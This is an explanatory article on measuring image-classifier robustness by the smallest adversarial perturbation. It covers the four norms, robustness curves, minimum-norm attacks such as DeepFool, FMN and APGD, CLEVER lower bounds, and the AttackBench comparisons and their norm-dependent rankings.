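# Scoring image classifiers by the smallest adversarial perturbation: minimal distances, norms and the half-distortion

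## What does it mean to score a classifier by the smallest change that fools it?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "ostrich". The program receives the picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels is a list of h × w brightness values, and a colour picture has three times as many because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that all values lie between 0 and 1. A classifier is therefore a function f from points in an n-dimensional space, with one dimension for each value, to the labels 1 to k. The network computes a score for each label and returns the one with the highest score.

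Such a program is usually graded by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy doesn't measure how the program labels slightly altered versions of those images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) slightly altered pictures that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had labelled correctly. A viewer could hardly tell the versions apart, but AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, chosen to make the prediction wrong.

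Perturbations chosen to fool a classifier do far more harm than random ones of the same size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced two networks to 0% accuracy with chosen perturbations of only about 0.06 per pixel, while random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

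Every possible image is a point in the n-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. The surface where regions meet is the decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation is a step from the original image across that boundary, and the length of the shortest such step measures how far the image can move in any direction before its label changes.

### The size of a change

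The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the image's n values. A norm is a rule that turns this list into one number, its size, which depends on the norm chosen. Four norms are in common use. For example, changing an "image" of only three values from (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) gives the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0).

| Norm | Rule | Calculation | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of changed values | first and second value | 2 |
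| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 | 0.7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) | 0.5 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | max(0.3, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 |

The formula ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) gives L1 when p is 1 and L2 when p is 2, and it approaches L∞ as p grows without limit. L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same instead of doubling it, but it is still called one. There is some disagreement about what L0 should count. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) counted pixels rather than values, so if the three numbers above were the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, the L0 size would be 1, not 2.

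### The minimal distance

The minimal distance of an image is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction wrong and still leaves a valid image. For an image x with true label y, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write it in *Adversarial Frontiers*, this is

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ.

The last condition keeps every altered value within the pixel range. The altered image may receive any wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues originally chose one wrong label in advance and looked for the nearest image that the classifier gave that label. The minimal distance is the smallest of these distances across all wrong labels.

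We can work all this out by hand for a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier labels the three-value image A if s(x) = −3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1.6 is positive, and B otherwise. For (0.5, 0.6, 0.2), s(x) is 2.5, so the classifier predicts A, which we assume is correct. For (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), s(x) is exactly 0, so it predicts B. The perturbation δ from the table therefore succeeds, with an L2 size of 0.5.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the distance from a point to a linear boundary in each norm. In L2 it is |s(x)| divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, here 2.5/5 = 0.5, so δ is the smallest perturbation that succeeds in that norm. In L∞ the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, which gives 2.5/7 ≈ 0.36, and the best perturbation raises the first value and lowers the second by that amount. In L1 the divisor is the largest absolute weight, which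 gives 2.5/4 = 0.625, with the whole change made to the second value. But the second value is only 0.6 and can't go below 0, so the best valid perturbation lowers it to 0 and raises the first value by about 0.033, for a minimal L1 distance of about 0.633. The minimal L0 distance is 2, because no single valid change brings s(x) to zero. Each norm therefore has its own minimal distance and, except by coincidence, its own smallest perturbation. For example, δ is the smallest in L2, but its L1 size is 0.7, which is more than 0.633.

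No such formula exists for a neural network, whose boundary is too irregular to write down compactly. In practice, an algorithm called an attack searches for small perturbations that fool the network, and the size of the smallest one it finds is an upper bound on the minimal distance. White-box attacks have full access to the model, including its parameters, so they can use its gradients, the rates at which its scores change with each pixel value. Black-box attacks can only submit images and read the outputs, which may be the scores for all labels or only the predicted label. The minimal distance is the same in both cases because its definition requires only that a perturbation exist, however hard it is to find.

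### Wrong compared with what?

The condition f(x + δ) ≠ y compares the new prediction with the true label. Much of the literature instead compares it with the original prediction, requiring f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined robustness this way, as the average size of the smallest perturbation that switches the predicted label. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that this comparison requires no true labels, so one can apply it to unlabelled images.

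The true-label rule and the original-prediction rule give the same distance for an image that the classifier gets right, but different distances for one it gets wrong. Under the true-label rule, a misclassified image has a minimal distance of 0, because it meets the condition without any change. Under the original-prediction rule, its minimal distance is the distance to the nearest boundary, as for any other image, even though crossing that boundary may well lead to the correct label. The classifier's score therefore improves when its wrong predictions are harder to change. Fawzi and colleagues mention the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every image. No perturbation ever changes its prediction, so it is perfectly robust by their definition but useless as a classifier. With ten equally common classes, the true-label rule would give 90% of its images a distance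 of 0.

Some evaluations instead leave out the misclassified images. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified. Under the true-label rule, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy has a distance of 0 for a fifth of its images. Dropping those images removes the zeros and makes an inaccurate classifier look better than it is.

Both rules arguably look at the wrong label. If a perturbation is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that answers "8" is correct, yet both rules count it as fooled. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, therefore prefer to compare the new prediction with the true label of the altered input. This gives a perfect classifier infinite robustness, whereas the other rules can give it a small finite value. They also show that the difference can be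 large, using a problem where inputs are strings of random bits and a rule outputs "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. If the learned rule checks 40 bits and the true rule checks 2, changing the learned rule's prediction takes about 20 bit flips on average, but producing an actual error never takes more than 3.

The objection is weaker for photographs, at least while the perturbations are small, because a change that a viewer can barely see does not alter what the picture shows. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) also points out that true labels are usually unavailable for the altered images. The original image's true label is a workable substitute, and using it counts misclassified images against the classifier, but it becomes less reliable as the distances grow.

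### From distances to a curve

A minimal distance belongs to one image, and a test set has thousands. The way to display them all is to ask, for each perturbation size, how many images survive it. The size in question is the budget, written ε: the largest perturbation that an evaluation allows the attacker. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less, which is the same as the share of images whose minimal distance exceeds ε. The robustness curve plots this share against ε:

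ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images).

At ε = 0 the curve gives the clean accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the curve, plotted the share of images lost instead, and called the version that uses the original prediction the "margin curve". The margin curve starts at zero whatever the classifier's accuracy.

Most published figures for robust accuracy are single points on such a curve. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, the standard budgets that Scionis and colleagues use for comparison are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞; for the larger pictures of ImageNet they are 40, 3.0 and 4/255. A budget of 8/255 in L∞ lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight grey levels. One can compute robust accuracy at any budget from the full set of minimal distances, but robust accuracy at a single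 budget shows only how many distances exceed it, not by how much.

An invented example makes this concrete. A classifier labels ten test images, gets two of them wrong from the start, and has these minimal distances under the true-label rule:

0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 3.0.

As an L2 distance on the 0-to-1 scale, 0.1 corresponds to changing a hundred values by 0.01 each, and 3.0 corresponds to turning nine greyscale pixels from black to white. The curve falls by ten percentage points each time the budget reaches another image's distance.

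| Budget ε | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 to just under 0.1 | 8 | 80% |
| from 0.1 to just under 0.2 | 7 | 70% |
| from 0.2 to just under 0.3 | 6 | 60% |
| from 0.3 to just under 0.4 | 5 | 50% |
| from 0.4 to just under 0.5 | 4 | 40% |
| from 0.5 to just under 0.6 | 3 | 30% |
| from 0.6 to just under 0.9 | 2 | 20% |
| from 0.9 to just under 3.0 | 1 | 10% |
| 3.0 and above | 0 | 0% |

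At a budget of exactly 0.5, robust accuracy is 30%. The image with distance 0.5 counts as fooled, since the attacker may use a perturbation of that size. The curve descends evenly from 0.1 to 0.6 and then flattens. Robust accuracy stays at 10% from 0.9 to 3.0 because of a single hard image, so a plot that stopped at 1.0 would not show whether that image can be fooled. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to extend the axis until the attack succeeds on every image, partly because an attack that can't do so even with an enormous budget is probably flawed.

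To produce a score, an evaluator must choose a norm, an attack and a summary statistic. The norm determines which changes count as small, and Göpfert and colleagues call both the norm and the budget "somewhat arbitrary choices". The attack determines how close the measured distances are to the true ones. If it found nothing smaller than 0.8 for the image whose minimal distance is 0.5, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 would be 40% instead of 30%. Attacks differ enough in this that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) relies on a separate benchmark, AttackBench, to rank them by how close they come to the smallest perturbation with a fixed amount of computation. The summary statistic can be robust accuracy at one budget, the mean or median distance, the area under the robust accuracy curve, or the half-distortion, which is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to half of clean accuracy.

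## How is the smallest perturbation found, and how far off can the estimate be?

The smallest perturbation can be computed exactly for a two-class linear classifier, and most attacks on neural networks use that result as an approximation. A two-class linear classifier picks its label from the sign of s(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The distance formulas that Göpfert and colleagues give for it all follow from a single inequality.

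Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To reach the boundary, where the score is zero, δ must satisfy w·δ = −s(x). Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The quantity ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, the dual of L∞ is L1, and the dual of L1 is L∞. Any δ that reaches the boundary must therefore have a size of at least |s(x)|/‖w‖_q. For every p there is also some δ that turns the inequality into an equality, so this size is achievable, and the minimal distance is

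d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q,

provided that the altered image stays within the pixel range. In L2, equality holds when δ points straight along w. In L∞ it holds when every value changes by the same amount, each in the direction that brings the score closer to zero.

A linear classifier with weights (5, −12) and b = 4.9 gives the two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.4) a score of 2.5 − 4.8 + 4.9 = 2.6. The minimal distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings this score to zero. The weights have Euclidean length 13, so the minimal L2 distance is 2.6/13 = 0.2, reached by a perturbation of about (−0.077, 0.185). The absolute values of the weights add up to 17, so the minimal L∞ distance is 2.6/17 ≈ 0.153, reached by a perturbation of about (−0.153, 0.153).

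A linear classifier with more than two labels has one score for each label. The boundary between the true label and another label is the set of points where their scores are equal, and applying the formula to the difference between the two scores gives the distance to that boundary. The minimal distance is the smallest of these distances over all the other labels.

### Why deep networks have no such formula

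A neural network alternates weighted sums with a non-linear step, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay positive, so it divides the space of images into pieces, each with its own linear function. The formula is exact inside one piece, but the nearest boundary may lie in another, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

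Probably no algorithm can find the smallest perturbation quickly for every network. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has any adversarial perturbation within a given budget is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Their proof relies on the ability of ReLU networks to compute any Boolean formula. A method that always found an adversarial perturbation when one existed could therefore also decide whether a formula can be made true, which is the standard example of a hard problem. The complementary problem, proving that no perturbation exists within that budget, is coNP-complete.

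These are worst-case results about networks built to encode formulas, and the smallest perturbation may be easier to find for a network trained on photographs. Exact solvers work on very small networks, but evaluators have to search for small perturbations on larger ones.

### Four ways to search

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, while a fixed-budget attack searches for any perturbation within a given budget that does so. The white-box versions of both use the gradient, which near the current image has the same role as the weights w of a linear classifier.

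**Repeated linearisation.** Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard built DeepFool (2016) directly on the linear formula. Write z_k for the network's score for label k and y for the true label. At the current image xₜ, DeepFool pretends that the scores are linear, computes the distance to the boundary with each rival,

|z_k(xₜ) − z_y(xₜ)| / ‖∇z_k(xₜ) − ∇z_y(xₜ)‖_q,

and steps to the nearest one. If the label has not changed, it linearises again at the new point and takes another step. On the two-pixel classifier the first step already gives the exact answer. On a network the path bends, and DeepFool stops once it has crossed the boundary, without going back to look for a shorter route.

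**A penalty.** Carlini and Wagner turn the problem into the minimisation of a sum. In L2, and in the version that accepts any wrong label, the sum is

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of z_k(x + δ), 0).

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is the true label's lead over its strongest rival, which is set to zero once a rival scores at least as high. A larger constant c favours a smaller lead over a smaller perturbation. In the two-pixel example, where the lead is s, c = 0.02 is too low because the sum is smallest at δ = (−0.05, 0.12), which only reduces s from 2.6 to 0.91. From about c = 0.031 upwards, the sum is smallest at the exact minimal perturbation, which has size 0.2.

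The choice of c matters more for a network, because the attack approaches the minimum through many small gradient steps. If c is far too high, the size term has little effect and the search can settle on a needlessly large perturbation. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation with different values of c, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

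The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor, Roli, Brendel and Biggio published in 2021, needs no such constant. It keeps a radius ε that changes during the run. Each iteration takes a gradient step that reduces the true label's lead, then pulls the perturbation back to size ε if it exceeds that. If the image now fools the classifier, the radius shrinks by a small fraction, and otherwise it grows. The fraction falls towards zero during the run, so the radius moves back and forth around the distance to the boundary in ever smaller steps. In the two-pixel example, a radius of 0.25 would shrink and one of 0.15 would grow, until both came close to 0.2.

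In 2026 Scionis and colleagues applied this rule to Auto-Projected Gradient Descent (APGD), a strong fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size. Their version, APGDmin, computes its first radius with the linear formula, using the gradient in place of w, and changes the radius during the attack. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial image so far.

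One can also run an unmodified fixed-budget attack at several budgets to search for the smallest one that succeeds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) starts at an L2 budget of 1. It halves the budget after each success and doubles it after each failure until one budget has succeeded and another has failed. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the gap between them, for ten runs in all. If the minimal distance were 0.2, an ideal attack would succeed at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and fail at 0.125, and the remaining six runs would narrow the gap to about 0.002.

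### Every success is an upper bound

An attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal distance, so it can overestimate that distance but never underestimate it. The measured robustness curve therefore never lies below the true curve, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Running more attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image can only bring the estimate closer to the true distance.

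Scionis and colleagues use this property to save computation when they compare a new classifier with an established one. If the new classifier's curve is already below the established one's after an attack that needs little compute, they reject it without running the more compute-intensive attack, which could only lower its curve further. This comparison is valid for the measured curves, but it doesn't prove that the established classifier is more robust, because an attack stronger than either of those used might lower the established classifier's curve by more than the new one's.

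Measuring the error requires exact distances, which Marro and Lombardi computed for small networks with a solver called MIPVerify. They trained nine networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and nine on CIFAR-10, each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For roughly 2,250 images per dataset, they compared the exact L∞ distance with the smallest distance found by a pool of six attacks plus random noise. The attacks included DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. On average, the pool's distances were 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% too large on CIFAR-10. With faster attack settings, the errors were 4.7% and 2.0%.

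The error was also regular. A straight line fitted to the exact and estimated distances explained more than 99% of the variation in both datasets. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, because one could correct for it. The correction would be unnecessary for ranking classifiers, since multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. Errors that differ between classifiers are much more damaging.

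It is unclear how far these small errors carry over to the networks that people compare in practice. The CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies between 32% and 56%, far below current standards. Marro and Lombardi also left out about 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases because the solver did not reach a sufficiently precise answer, and attacks may do worse on those. On large networks, an attack sometimes finds no adversarial perturbation. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) report this for 4% of the images on a network trained on perturbed images to resist attack. They assigned those images the largest distance found for any other image, a convention that gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance.

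### Lower bounds, and an estimate of one

Formal verification can give a lower bound on the minimal distance. A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the label, and if it succeeds, the minimal distance is at least that size. An image may still be safe at a given size even if the verifier finds no proof. If a verifier proves an image safe up to 0.15 and an attack succeeds at 0.25, the minimal distance lies between the two. Marro and Lombardi warn that either bound may be arbitrarily far from the true distance.

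CLEVER was an attempt to get a lower bound cheaply enough for large networks. The method, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, generalises the linear formula. Let m(x) be the true label's lead over a rival, and suppose that the dual norm of its gradient never exceeds L anywhere within a distance R of the image. The lead can then fall by at most L for each unit of distance, so the rival cannot overtake within

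min(m(x)/L, R).

For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of w and the expression gives the exact distance, as long as R is large enough. For a network, it gives a lower bound if L is known. But finding the largest gradient norm in a whole region is hard, so CLEVER estimates L from random samples. It draws points around the image, groups them into batches and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, to these maxima and uses the distribution's finite upper limit as its estimate of L.

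If the samples miss the steepest places, the estimate of L is too small and the supposed lower bound is too large. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that an estimate of a lower bound is not guaranteed to be one, and that CLEVER, like attacks, fails under gradient masking, where a network's gradients give little or misleading information about the boundary. Rounding every pixel to a few levels has this effect, because it makes the scores flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The sampled gradients are then zero and the CLEVER score is as large as R allows, even if a tiny change would carry the image over a jump.

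*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, before the final step that can flatten their gradients, and samples enough points to escape a small masked region around the image. The paper accepts that layers with no usable gradient, such as rounding, are a problem, and substitutes a smooth approximation for them when computing gradients. This answers the staircase example if the evaluator knows about the rounding, but the more general objection remains, because a random sample can still miss a steep place in a network that nobody has deliberately masked.

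Siedel and colleagues found that CLEVER scores are often too high to be lower bounds on the smallest adversarial distance. They computed the scores on CIFAR-10 images with the number of samples that CLEVER's inventors recommend, and compared each score with the distance of a successful attack. A score above that distance cannot be a lower bound. In L2, 15% of the scored images had such a score on an ordinary network, 17% on a network trained with random noise and other random alterations, and 14% on one trained against attacks. In L∞, the figure for the noise-trained network was 54%, and its average CLEVER score (0.0128) exceeded its average attack distance (0.0102). Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise had smoothed the network at the kind of random points that CLEVER samples. CLEVER scores can also be far too low. In L1, the average for the ordinary network was 0.18,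 against an attack distance of 3.66. A CLEVER score therefore doesn't establish whether a classifier is weak or robust.

### Comparing the attacks

The smallest perturbation can't be proven for most large networks, so the score's accuracy depends on the attack. Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but they use different models, settings and amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. They tested 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 classifiers. They ran only the more promising ones on four ImageNet classifiers, because those tests take more computation.

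AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward pass (which computes the scores) and each backward pass (which computes the gradient) as one query. It wraps the model in a program that counts the queries. Once an attack has used them up, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code can keep running without modification but gains no further information. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation found at any point in the run, because some implementations return only their last one.

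To judge an attack, one would like to know the true minimal distances. AttackBench substitutes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found for each image. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier. Let A be the area under the robustness curve that one attack produces, A* the area under the frontier, ρ the clean accuracy, and ε₀ the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The attack's optimality on that model is

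(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that equals the frontier on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. AttackBench then averages over the models.

An attack can score high on this scale even when its distances are much too large. In the earlier robustness curve of ten invented images, one hard image has a distance of 3.0 and the rest have 0.9 or less. If the frontier has found these distances exactly, ρ is 80%, ε₀ is 3.0 and A* is 0.6. An attack whose distances are all 20% too large then has an area of 0.66 and scores 1.74/1.8, or about 97%. An attack that doubles every distance still scores 83%. The scores stay high because the hard image makes ε₀ large, and errors on the other images are small compared with ε₀.

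These attacks came first:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L∞ | APGDt, 97.6% | APGDt, 99.2% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. APGDt is a form of APGD that aims at several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. The strong showing of APGD means that a good fixed-budget attack with a search over budgets can compete with attacks designed to find minimal distances. FMN was among the five best in three of the four norms on CIFAR-10. DeepFool did badly: one implementation scored only 41% in L2 on CIFAR-10, having used about a quarter of its permitted queries. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so that its raw length does not dictate the length of the step, and the top-ranked ones all vary their step size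 during the run.

The same attack can give very different results in different software. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scored 26%. By default, the library's version starts from five random points instead of one, which uses up the queries before the search reaches small budgets. On ImageNet in L2, two versions of APGD scored 95.9% and 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that they differed in their default loss function, the quantity that the attack tries to optimise. They also count five programming errors in published attacks and describe three, which make one version each of DeepFool, FMN and the Brendel–Bethge attack crash under certain conditions. An unsuitable default setting is harder to notice than a crash because it still produces a complete set of plausible distances, though they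 are far too large.

### Combining attacks

No attack in AttackBench reached 100% optimality, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found. Scionis and colleagues therefore look for combinations of attacks. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and APGDmin, which they also run from several random starting points and against particular wrong labels. Running the whole pool gives the frontier but takes far too many queries for routine use. A selection procedure therefore builds an ensemble that needs fewer queries. At each step it adds the attack, or the extra queries for an attack already chosen, that gains the most optimality per query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

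They chose the ensembles on 17 defences, meaning classifiers trained or modified to resist perturbations, and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. The comparison was with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the standard tool for measuring robust accuracy at one budget. These are the results on the 13 held-out defences at 12,000 queries, with AutoAttack's averages calculated from its scores on the individual models:

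| Norm | Ensemble at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack | Ensemble's mean optimality | AutoAttack's mean optimality | Ensemble at least as strong at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 5 of 13 |

The ensemble's optimality on the held-out defences was between 98.1% and 99.8% in L0, for which AutoAttack has no version. The ensembles were also more consistent than AutoAttack, whose uneven errors can put classifiers in the wrong order. In L2, AutoAttack's optimality ranged from 93.7% on one ImageNet model to almost 100% on a CIFAR-10 model, while the ensemble's lowest value was 98.4%.

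The comparison of whole curves somewhat favours the ensembles. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below a line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The last column of the table avoids this problem because it compares robust accuracy at the budgets for which AutoAttack was designed. The ensemble still leads clearly in L2, by 1.5 percentage points on average, and slightly in L1. In L∞, AutoAttack is ahead by 0.2 points on average and finds more successful perturbations on 8 of the 13 defences, so the ensemble's L∞ distances are demonstrably too large for some images.

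The frontier is only the best result from one pool of attacks, all of them white-box and gradient-based. Scionis and colleagues state that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. All the attacks may fail on such a defence, and an ensemble could then score close to 100% even though its distances were far too large.

AttackBench, which is also restricted to gradient-based attacks, included one defence that obscures its gradients. The seven best L2 implementations scored between 83.5% and 95.8% on it, compared with 97.9% to 98.9% on an undefended network. Such wide disagreement is a useful warning, but close agreement would not show that the distances are right. Black-box attacks need no gradients, so they are an obvious check. Siedel and colleagues found that even on an ordinary network, the black-box attack HopSkipJump produced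 smaller L∞ perturbations than their gradient-based attack on some of 20 images, although not on average. The frontier uses only one distance per image from each attack, so black-box attacks could be added to the pool once there is a fair way to count their queries.

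## How do the norm and the pixel scale change the score?

Even with a perfect attack, the size of the smallest perturbation depends on the norm and on the scale of the pixel values. Each norm favours a different kind of change. L0 counts only how many values change, so the smallest L0 perturbation often changes a few values by a large amount. In L1, changing one value by 0.5 gives the same size as changing fifty values by 0.01 each. L2 gives disproportionate weight to large changes, which favours perturbations that spread over many values. In L∞, once one value has changed by eight grey levels, changing all the others by eight levels does not increase the size.

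The table gives the sizes of four invented perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three channels each). The last column compares them with the usual budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Within the budget for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 values from black to white | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | L1 only |
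| 100 values by 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | L1 and L2 |
| All values by 2 grey levels | 3,072 | 24.1 | 0.43 | 0.008 | L2 and L∞ |
| All values by 8 grey levels | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | L∞ only |

An attack within the L1 budget cannot shift the whole picture by two grey levels, and an attack within the L∞ budget cannot turn any single value from black to white.

### Why a ranking in one norm does not settle another

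Göpfert and colleagues set out how far the norms can diverge. For any perturbation δ of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n · ‖δ‖∞.

If δ changes a single value, its L∞, L2 and L1 sizes are equal. If δ changes all n values by the same amount, its L1 size is √n times its L2 size and n times its L∞ size.

The same inequalities hold for minimal distances. For example, the minimal L∞ distance can't exceed the minimal L2 distance, because the smallest successful L2 perturbation has an L∞ size no larger than its L2 size.

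These limits are too loose to rank classifiers, because √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour picture, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. If a CIFAR-10 picture has a minimal L∞ distance of 8/255 on one classifier, its minimal L2 distance there can be anything from 0.031 to 1.74. If its L∞ distance on another classifier is only 4/255, its L2 distance there can be anything from 0.016 to 0.87, so the second classifier may well be more robust in L2. Only an L∞ distance more than 55 times as large would guarantee a larger L2 distance.

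Göpfert and colleagues point out that robustness in L∞ implies robustness in the other norms at the same numerical budget. This is not very useful in practice, because an image that is safe up to 8/255 in L∞ is guaranteed to be safe only up to 0.031 in L2, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget.

Changing the norm can reverse the ranking of two simple linear classifiers. Suppose a picture has 100 values, all at 0.5. Classifier P looks at one value and changes its prediction when that value falls by 0.2. Classifier Q adds up all 100 values and changes its prediction when the sum falls by 5.

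| Minimal distance | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Classifier Q | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Q is more robust in L0, L1 and L2, but P is four times as robust in L∞. An L∞ attacker can lower every value by 0.05 at once, which is enough to fool Q but has little effect on P.

Göpfert and colleagues prove that switching between L1, L2 and L∞ only stretches or compresses the robustness curve of a linear classifier. The factor depends on the weights, so it differs between P and Q. If the boundary is curved, the robustness curve can also change shape, and then no conversion factor can turn one norm's curve into another's. In their example, a classifier of two-dimensional points has a parabola as its boundary, and every test point lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The L2 curve drops in a single jump, while the L1 and L∞ curves drop in several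 steps because the distances in those norms vary from point to point.

### Thirty defences in four norms

Scionis and colleagues measured how much rankings depend on the norm in practice. They ran their attack ensembles on 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences in all four norms, and ranked the defences in each norm by the area under the robustness curve. These are the places of six of the CIFAR-10 defences:

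| Defence | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
| C8 | L1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| C11 | L2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| C16 | L0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |
| C10 | L∞ | 19th | 16th | 13th | 9th |

These rankings reflect large differences in accuracy. At the usual L∞ budget, C6 still classifies 66.7% of the images correctly, compared with 35.7% for C8. At the usual L1 budget, C8 does better, with 51.7% correct against 7.8% for C6.

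C6's collapse in L1 must come largely from big changes to individual values. An L1 budget of 12, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by only about one grey level. A perturbation that changes no value by more than eight levels is also within the L∞ budget, and the L∞ attacks failed on about two thirds of the images. So unless those attacks missed something, the successful L1 perturbation for more than half of the images must have changed at least one value by more than the eight levels C6 was trained to resist.

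Across all 20 defences, the L∞ ranking is almost unrelated to the L1 and L2 rankings. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. Calculated from the published rankings, the correlation is 0.93 between L1 and L2, but −0.01 between L1 and L∞ and 0.05 between L2 and L∞. Much of this difference comes from how the defences were trained. Twelve were trained against L∞ alone. Eleven of them take the first eleven places in L∞, but none of the twelve reaches the top five in L1 or L2. A different mix of defences would give different correlations.

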